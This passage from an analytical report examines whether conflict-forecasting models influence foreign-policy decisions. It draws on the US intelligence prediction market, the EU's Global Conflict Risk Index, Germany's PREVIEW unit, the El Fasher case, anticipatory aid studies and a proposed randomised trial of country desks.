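From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon, and the price served as a probability. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it.

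To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals and compared the answers with five possible explanations (*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, 2022).

| Explanation | Interviewees whose answers fitted it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
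| Lack of interest: decision-makers did not find probabilities useful | 56% |
| Perceived efficacy: people did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The system was hard to use | 8% |
| The method was not transparent | 8% |

The top three held up, but only two people supported each of the other two. These are perceptions, though, and the key interview question was how to make new forecasting projects last, not why this one had failed. Most of the interviewees also had some connection to forecasting projects or academic researchers.

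The low figure for transparency is surprising, because suppliers work hard to explain their models' scores. When Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a forecast, many interviewees did want an explanation of the method. But an explanation won't help much if nobody's job includes reading the forecast. Interviewees put more hope in a senior official who would specifically ask for the forecasts.

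One interviewee argued that most important decisions do not depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. This holds for the mediation in the earlier example, which is worthwhile at both levels, but not for the troop deployment, which is a clear loss at 20% and breaks even at 40%. Another interviewee suspected that middle managers feared a record of their own errors.

Neglecting the market may also have been partly reasonable. A comparison using 99 forecasts found that the market's probabilities were closer to the truth than those in intelligence reports, but *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that comparison, disputes the conclusion.

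### Maps, rankings, decimals and summaries

The experiments with officials compared words and numbers. The case against some other common displays rests on arithmetic, and the remedies below are advice.

If a map colours provinces red once their forecast probability reaches 10%, provinces at 11% and 80% look the same, while provinces at 9% and 11% look different. A large, nearly empty province also takes up more of the map than a crowded city. Printing the probability on each province solves the first problem, and a list sorted by population at risk helps with the second.

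Rankings don't show how much risk differs between countries. The country in second place may have almost the same risk of instability as the first, or a tenth of it. A country can also rise in the ranking because others have become safer. An official should be able to see each country's forecast probability of instability for this month and last month, next to the base rate.

Decimals in a forecast imply an accuracy that nobody could check, so a forecast of 23.7% can be reported as "about one in four" without losing anything that matters. To confirm that events with that forecast happen between 23.2% and 24.2% of the time, the model's makers would need about 28,000 such forecasts.

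A single figure also doesn't show how much the forecast might change. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability of an event from analysts' confidence in their conclusion. A model might put the risk at 20% in two countries, one with weekly reports from every province and one where half the data is missing. The second estimate deserves less confidence, and new information should move it more. Most conflict forecasts come without any measure of uncertainty, according to Hegre and colleagues, although users want one.

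Chatbots can now turn a forecasting model's score into a paragraph of explanation, but the nearest experiment supports a different use. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters chatbot assistants to consult and report that such assistants improve accuracy. Questioning an assistant takes more work than reading a finished summary. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. A busy reader is unlikely to catch such errors, so a sensible precaution is to take the score, the base rate and the date of the data directly from the forecasting model's output, where the chatbot can't alter them.

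### When a human reviewer helps

The usual safeguard is to have a person review each score before anyone acts on it. UNSSC, the UN's staff college, argued for human judgement after a panel of UN and civil society practitioners at the 2026 Data for Peace conference. Analysts may learn of new tensions through local relationships before these appear in any dataset. Human oversight also keeps decisions explainable and ensures that someone is accountable for them. *Preventing climate-change related conflict*, a policy brief from the Norwegian research institute NUPI, similarly recommends supporting warning projects with local roots. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because much of the evidence is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases a new one resembles.

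These are good reasons to think that people know things a model does not, but it is less certain that they weigh that knowledge well. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have had better Brier scores if they had answered 50% to everything.

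Two minutes of reading about this overconfidence improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a good improvement for so little reading, but the average was still worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score.

The survey measured quick reactions, mostly to questions about current facts. Careful work can instead be underconfident, as 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were in a study Friedman cites. A reviewer with a week to write an assessment may be underconfident like the Canadian analysts, while one with ten minutes for the whole list is closer to the people in the survey.

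Even a reviewer with some skill can make the results worse. Suppose a reviewer examines the imaginary model's 15 warnings and rejects seven, six of them false alarms and one correct. Precision rises from 20% to 25%. Suppose also that each remaining warning leads to the $10 million mediation from the earlier example, which averts $200 million in losses when conflict is coming. The seven rejections save $70 million in mediation but forgo $200 million in averted losses, so the review reduces the net benefit by $130 million.

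| | Warnings acted on | Followed by violence | Cost | Loss averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 15 | 3 | $150 million | $600 million | $450 million |
| With review | 8 | 2 | $80 million | $400 million | $320 million |

By rejecting seven warnings, the reviewer saved $70 million in mediation but lost $200 million when violence followed one of them. That is a rate of 14%, well above the 5% at which mediation breaks even. An office should therefore record the warnings its reviewers reject as well as those they approve.

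Human review is most likely to add information when the reviewer has evidence the model lacks, such as news of a military alliance formed last week, and the authority to change the result. Reviewers should also check countries with low scores, because otherwise nobody looks for cases the model missed. According to Bressan, officials in the EU's system can request up to five priority countries beyond those chosen in the yearly cycle.

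Friedman cites substantial evidence that people's first impressions anchor their later judgements. A reviewer who sees the model's score of 20% before thinking about the country will probably settle on something close to 20%, so their agreement is only weak confirmation of the model's forecast. The reviewer's estimate is more independent if they write down a probability, with a reason, before seeing the score.

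A reviewer who has approved 100 scores without changing any may have a very good model, or may be approving scores without checking them. The office can find out which by using the method of the aircraft experiments. It gives reviewers old forecasts with the country names and dates removed, along with the evidence available at the time, and replaces some of the scores with wrong ones. If reviewers approve the wrong scores as readily as the real ones, their review does not protect against the model's errors.

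## Whether forecasts have changed decisions

A ministry can test its model well, train its reviewers and still make the same decisions it would have made without a forecast. Evaluators can tell whether a forecast changed a decision only if they know what officials would have done without it, and institutions seldom record that. Most published evidence is about things that are easier to observe, such as whether officials use data at all.

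### What would count as evidence

The table lists the possible findings from weakest to strongest.

| Finding | Evidence for it | Why it may mean little |
|---|---|---|
| A tool exists | A website, a budget line | Perhaps nobody looks at it. |
| Officials open it | Log-ins, survey answers | They may read the score and do nothing. |
| A policy paper cites it | A briefing or country list that includes the score | The score may support a choice officials had already made. |
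| A decision differs | A record of what officials intended before they saw the forecast, or a comparison with similar offices that had none | The new decision may be worse. |
| Violence is lower | A comparison of similar places with and without the resulting action | Few studies have enough cases. |

A ministry may cite a forecast that did not change its decision. Suppose it picks ten priority countries, all of them in the model's top 20. If nine of the ten had a war or a coup last year, officials would probably have picked those nine without the model, so the model probably changed one choice at most.

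### The European Union

The EU has published more about its system, the Global Conflict Risk Index, than most institutions have about theirs. The index covers 140 countries. According to the Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*, the model multiplies the probability of conflict over the next four years by its likely intensity in battle deaths. A country with a 10% risk of a war that would kill 5,000 people therefore gets the same score as one with a 50% risk of a war that would kill 1,000, although the two may need different preparations.

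The European Commission's *Updated toolset for EU Conflict Analysis and Conflict Early Warning* (2023) contains the rules for using this score. A country should fall in one of the index's top three categories, the lowest of which is "moderate-low". Officials also look for opportunities for prevention and for aid programmes that the EU could adjust. A country that has had an EU conflict analysis in the past three years is exempt from a new one however high its score, though officials can update the old one. The score therefore helps to decide which countries are eligible, and senior managers pick the ten priorities.

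These rules date from September 2023 and merged the early warning system with a separate screening of conflicts. Together, the two processes had produced more than 65 reports since 2020. The European Commission says they helped shape political engagement, aid programmes, mediation support and election observation. This claim comes from the institutions that run the system, and it names no country, programme or sum of money. Many of the reports may also have had little to do with forecasts, because one of the two processes was designed to meet a requirement, in EU law since 2021, for a conflict analysis when planning aid in fragile countries.

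The EU monitors each priority country for two years, and its diplomats then report whether the recommendations have been carried out. These reports could show that the EU acted, but not that it would have acted differently without the index. Outsiders can't check either point, because the list of priority countries is secret and the action plans have restricted circulation by default. Bressan also found that country teams usually get no extra budget and are not bound to follow the recommendations.

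Spending records are more revealing than internal reports because they show what governments did. Bressan cites research on three countries where outsiders had warned of conflict: Georgia before 2008, Mali before 2012 and Burkina Faso before 2015. In each case, serious spending began only after the crisis. This is good evidence that warnings often fail to prompt spending, but poor evidence about the EU's index, because the EU has run its warning system only since 2014, or 2012 if the early work counts.

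The European Commission published an independent evaluation of this work, *External Evaluation of EU’s Support to Conflict Prevention and Peacebuilding (2013-2018)*, in 2020. According to a summary by the think tank ECDPM, *How the EU can step up its support to conflict prevention*, EU support contributed to signed peace agreements and helped prevent some local conflicts, but had limited success in reducing violence over the longer term. The evaluation covers everything the EU did for peace, so it can't separate the effect of choosing countries well from the effect of the projects.

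### What officials told the EU's survey

The organisers of the March 2025 workshop in Brussels surveyed the participating policymakers. Schvitz and colleagues report that most respondents regularly used quantitative data, but few used AI tools. The main barriers they named were limited access to data and tools, too little training and expertise, and doubts about the quality and reliability of the data. They were also short of time and wanted tools that would feed directly into their reports and briefings.

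The proceedings give no sample size or percentages. The workshop had 124 registered participants, but these included researchers and people from outside the EU institutions, so the number of respondents is unknown. People who sign up for a workshop on conflict forecasting are probably more interested in data than their colleagues, so if few of them used AI tools in early 2025, the share on an ordinary country desk was probably even lower. Chatbots have spread quickly since then, so the result may be out of date.

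Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure only whether officials open the tools. The workshop's participants wanted evaluations to establish how tools influence decisions, and warned against picking out isolated successes. One presenter recalled that policymakers had paid little attention to early forecasts from random forests, the method used in several of the models discussed above. Panellists added that many desk officers have trouble reading data, and that some decision-makers put more trust in intelligence gathered by people.

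### The German Foreign Office

Germany's Foreign Office has a data unit called PREVIEW. In *KI in der Krisenfrüherkennung*, a presentation for a symposium on AI, ministry diplomat Mangelsdorf (2020) explained that PREVIEW's machine-learning models mainly forecast conflict deaths and that a working group from several ministries uses the results. Mangelsdorf warned on one slide that the models are not causal, and noted on another that readers usually like maps and want products they can take in quickly.

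According to *Crisis Early Warning* (Bressan 2021), the model produced a list of high-risk countries every quarter. The working group also met quarterly to discuss risks over the next 24 months, then sent recommendations to a more senior coordination group. Neither group had substantial power over foreign policy. Whether anyone used an analysis often depended on the rank of the team that wrote it and on the enthusiasm of individual officials.

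A 2020 paper from the German parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag, describes a German humanitarian aid scheme for extreme weather that releases money automatically once a forecast reaches a set threshold. The paper also presents PREVIEW as a way to make emerging conflicts visible, but does not tie it to any payments.

Germany has continued to invest in the field. In September 2025 the Foreign Office and a research centre at the military university in Munich held a conference for more than 120 people. The Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025) reports that participants agreed that models are valuable only when people understand, trust and act on them. It gives no example of a forecast that changed a decision, and participants asked for more case studies at future meetings. The German documents show that officials from several ministries discussed the forecasts,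 but not that the forecasts changed a decision.

The German government told parliament in a written answer, *Krisenfrüherkennung des Auswärtigen Amts* (2019), that the results of its forecasts must be transparent and reproducible. If the ministry has kept to this rule, it could run a better test by recreating its old quarterly lists and comparing them with what it funded in the following months.

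### The Water, Peace and Security partnership

The partnership's forecasting tool uses more than 80 environmental, economic and social variables. Unlike the EU and the German Foreign Office, the partnership has no foreign policy of its own, so someone in a government, an aid agency or a local community has to see the forecast and decide to act on it.

NUPI doubts that many people in the threatened places can act on the forecasts, because they often lack access to the tool or the expertise to use it, and many forecasts aren't detailed enough to guide action in a particular area. For Lake Turkana in Kenya, the partnership built a dashboard that displays past conflict, rainfall and soil moisture together with local reports on the condition of water points. A county official could use it to decide which water point to repair, but that decision would depend mostly on current information and very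 little on the tool's 86% accuracy figure. NUPI's brief doesn't mention any decision that the forecasts or the dashboard changed.

NUPI also argues that more sophisticated systems could make a timely response less likely. If local people don't understand how outsiders produced a warning, they have less reason to trust it, and interpreting it takes time. This is plausible, but the brief gives no example of a better forecast slowing a response.

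### The United Nations

UN agencies plan their own programmes, and the UN's humanitarian chief controls its central emergency fund. The Security Council decides on peacekeeping missions and sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can block them regardless of the forecast. Senior officials also hold regular reviews of countries at risk, but these are confidential.

For several years, UN agencies have released money based on forecasts of floods and drought. There is much less evidence that conflict forecasts have affected decisions. FAO's proposed fund and INFORM Warning are both too new to have produced any. PRIO has said that governments and agencies rarely disclose the role of its forecasts, so the effect could be larger than outsiders can see.

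### The United States after the 2025 cuts

The Global Fragility Act of 2019 requires the US government to consider measures of violence and fragility, as well as national security interests, when it chooses countries for ten-year prevention plans. In 2022 the Biden administration chose Haiti, Libya, Mozambique, Papua New Guinea and five countries in coastal West Africa. It did not choose Syria or Yemen, which had far more violence than most of those countries, so it did not base its choice on these measures alone.

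In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which would have carried out much of this work, and abolished the State Department bureau responsible for conflict prevention. Even accurate warnings are of little use if they depended on these offices for a response.

The cuts also affected the data. FEWS NET, an American famine-warning network, went offline for several months from January 2025. USAID stopped funding a survey programme that had been one of the main sources of infant mortality figures for poor countries, though a foundation later paid for some of the surveys to continue. Infant mortality is an input to CAST and several other models, so missing surveys could gradually make their forecasts worse.

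Other donors have not filled the gap. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues put the 2025 shortfall in humanitarian funding at $32 billion. Participants in the EU workshop also worried about shrinking budgets, especially for data collection. The cuts make it harder to judge forecasts by what governments did next, because a government that did not act on a warning in 2025 may have had no money to respond.

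### Is the obstacle political will or imprecise warnings?

Forecasters often blame inaction on a lack of political will, as Monnier and colleagues do in their essay for New York University's Center on International Cooperation. They write that the problem is an aversion to action, caused by poor incentives and a low tolerance for risk, rather than weak evidence. Yet they also describe problems that are weaknesses in the warnings themselves: decision-makers typically demand more certainty before acting, warnings often come too late, and a system may detect violence without explaining its causes, which makes it hard to know what to do.

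Meyer, De Franco and Otto challenge the usual explanation in *Warning about War* (2019). They argue that a warning is an attempt to persuade, and that its success depends on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the person warning and the person receiving it. Bressan, drawing on their work, argues that nobody can expect leaders to react to vague warnings from unclear sources, and that people who want leaders to listen need to be credible and recognise the trade-offs leaders face.

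Whether forecasts have changed decisions is still debated. The Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* (2026), a report on the June 2026 Data for Peace conference, asks whether the field is finally closing the gap between warning and action, and what trust, accountability and political will are needed. About 150 people attended in Stockholm and more than 1,500 registered for the online day. This is good evidence of interest in forecasting, but not evidence that forecasts influence decisions.

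The two explanations can be tested against each other because they lead to different expectations.

| Situation | If imprecision is the obstacle | If political will is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Vague warning, cheap action | Officials usually act | Officials often do nothing |
| Vague warning, expensive action | Officials do nothing | Officials do nothing |
| Precise warning, expensive action | Officials usually act | Officials often do nothing |

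In most of the cases people cite as failures of political will, a vague warning was followed by no expensive action. Those cases can't show whether the government lacked the will to act or the warning was too vague to justify the expense, because the result would be the same either way. In the earlier worked example, a 20% risk justified a desk review and mediation but not a $1 billion troop deployment, so a government would have been right to refuse to send troops on such a warning.

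In the EU, a high score leads to analysis, which costs little, and usually brings no new money. Officials may be sensibly discounting imprecise warnings, or they may be writing reports so they can appear to be doing something. If they are discounting sensibly, money should follow when the risk later becomes clearer. Spending in Georgia, Mali and Burkina Faso suggests that it often does not follow until fighting starts.

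Precise warnings do sometimes lead to expensive action. In January 2022, with Russian troops massed near Ukraine, Britain sent Ukraine thousands of anti-tank missiles. The warning came from spies and satellites, not from a forecasting model. French intelligence saw the same build-up but thought Russia had too much to lose to attempt an invasion, so governments reacted differently to much the same evidence, as Meyer, De Franco and Otto would expect.

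### El Fasher

Sudan suggests that a precise warning may not be enough to change decisions. Bressan mentions the outbreak of its civil war in April 2023 as the kind of event that the EU's horizon scanning, a review of news and expert opinion, can pick up about six months ahead. By 2024 there was a much more specific danger, to the city of El Fasher in Darfur.

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting the Sudanese army, laid siege to the Darfur city of El Fasher in the spring of 2024. The year before, the RSF and its allies had killed thousands of people from the Masalit ethnic group in El Geneina, another city in Darfur. In April 2024 the American ambassador to the UN warned that El Fasher was on the brink of a large-scale massacre. In June the Security Council demanded an end to the siege. Researchers at Yale University published satellite images of burned villages.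 In 2025 they also published images of an earth wall that the RSF was building around the city, making it harder for people to escape.

The RSF captured El Fasher on 26 October 2025. The UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days.

These warnings named the place, the likely attackers and the people in danger about 18 months ahead. They were much more precise than a forecast of a 20% risk for a whole country, so it is hard to argue that governments held back because the warnings were vague. Governments could have responded without sending troops, for example by putting more pressure on the countries suspected of arming the RSF or paying for more help for people trying to leave.

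Britain's response is unusually well documented. According to the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, which scrutinises British aid, officials considered four options for preventing atrocities in Sudan in late 2024 and chose the least ambitious, citing limited resources. That option included an extra £10 million for the Red Cross and other organisations. On the scale of evidence above, the warnings reached a decision paper and may have changed a decision slightly, but not enough to protect the city.

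El Fasher is strong evidence that clear warnings can fail. A lack of will may not have been the whole cause, since the British officials had a limited budget and no outside government controlled the RSF. People also remember the case because the warning came true. A fair test would compare what governments did after every equally specific warning, including those that no massacre followed.

The case shows little about machine-made forecasts, because people produced the important warnings. A model might even have understated the danger. VIEWS forecasts deaths in fighting that involves a government, but UCDP classifies the deliberate killing of civilians by an armed group as one-sided violence. Even a perfect VIEWS forecast of battle deaths in Sudan would have left out most of the massacre.

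### Does early aid work?

Aid for floods and drought provides the best evidence that acting on a forecast can help people. In July 2020 the UN's World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh, days before severe floods reached their peak. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones that had received nothing. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later.

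The comparison between recipients and people who got nothing shows that the cash helped, but only partly shows that sending it early helped, because it combines the benefit of the money with the benefit of the timing. The most useful comparison for a forecaster is between households that get money before a flood and households that get the same amount afterwards.

FAO studied the drought support it gave livestock herders in Kenya in 2017 and estimated a benefit of about $3.50 for every dollar spent. That estimate comes from a drought that did occur, so it leaves out the cost of false alarms. If the same aid went out on conflict warnings with a precision of 20%, and had no value when no conflict followed, the average benefit would be 3.5 × 0.2, or $0.70 per dollar. Precision would have to reach about 29% for the aid to cover its cost. Cash would do better because poor families benefit from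 it even if no conflict follows, but stockpiles that expire unused would not.

Results from floods may not apply to conflict for other reasons too. A flood forecast often gives a few days' notice of an event that aid cannot cause or prevent. A conflict forecast may cover events months away, and armed groups can steal the aid or change their plans in response to it. People may also flee before the money reaches them.

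Comparable evaluations for conflict are hard to find. A useful one would require an organisation to release aid many times in response to conflict forecasts, and hardly any have done so. The flood and drought studies support giving people help early when a forecast is reliable, but they don't establish that conflict forecasts are reliable enough.

### A trial that could settle the question

A group of governments or agencies could test whether forecasts change decisions by giving forecasts to different offices at different times. Suppose the group has a combined 60 country desks. For the first six months, no desk receives forecasts, and every desk keeps a log of its decisions. A lottery then picks 12 desks to start receiving forecasts. Another 12 join every six months, so all 60 have forecasts in the last half-year of a three-year trial.

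This design is practical because every desk can eventually get the forecasts. The comparison also remains fair when an outside event, such as a budget cut halfway through, reduces spending everywhere, because it affects both the desks with forecasts and those still waiting. Desks that share an office should start together, since colleagues will talk about the forecasts.

Each month, the desk officer writes down the country's risk and any preventive action the desk plans to take, with its cost. Officers who receive the forecast then read it and record whether they changed anything and why. They should also log decisions to do nothing. Someone who doesn't know which desks have forecasts should judge which entries count as preventive decisions, because an enthusiastic officer might describe a routine phone call as prevention.

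The desks still waiting for the forecast should get something too, such as a one-page chart of recent violence. Otherwise a difference between the groups might be due only to the monthly reminder to think about prevention. If the chart works as well as the forecast, the organisation can save the cost of the model.

Suppose desks without forecasts take a new preventive decision in 20% of half-years. A trial of this size would have just over an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Detecting a rise to 30% would require about 200 desks, so the trial could easily miss a modest effect.

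Because a changed decision may not be a better one, the organisers should also check whether the desks with forecasts moved money towards countries that later had violence, and what happened in the countries that lost money. As in a silent trial, the person who holds the forecasts should be able to pass on an extreme warning about a country whose desk is still waiting for them.

A larger version could also test the dispute over political will. The organisers would give some desks only a probability and others a detailed warning that names provinces, armed groups and possible responses. Separately, they would give half the desks a small fund to spend without further approval.

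| Result | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|
| Only detailed warnings change decisions | Imprecise warnings |
| Forecasts change decisions only at desks with a fund | Lack of money or authority |
| Neither detail nor money makes a difference | Lack of interest, or forecasts that tell officials nothing new |

Separating these effects would require several times as many desks, and the fund would test desk officers' willingness to act, not ministers'. Ministers decide on troops and sanctions too rarely for a trial, so the best available evidence about their willingness would be a complete record of warnings and responses.

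The trial could not show that forecasts reduce violence. If 60 peaceful countries each had a 5% risk of an onset per year, only about nine onsets would occur in three years, far too few for a comparison. To find out whether the changed decisions save lives, researchers would have to randomise the help itself, as in the provincial lotteries described earlier.
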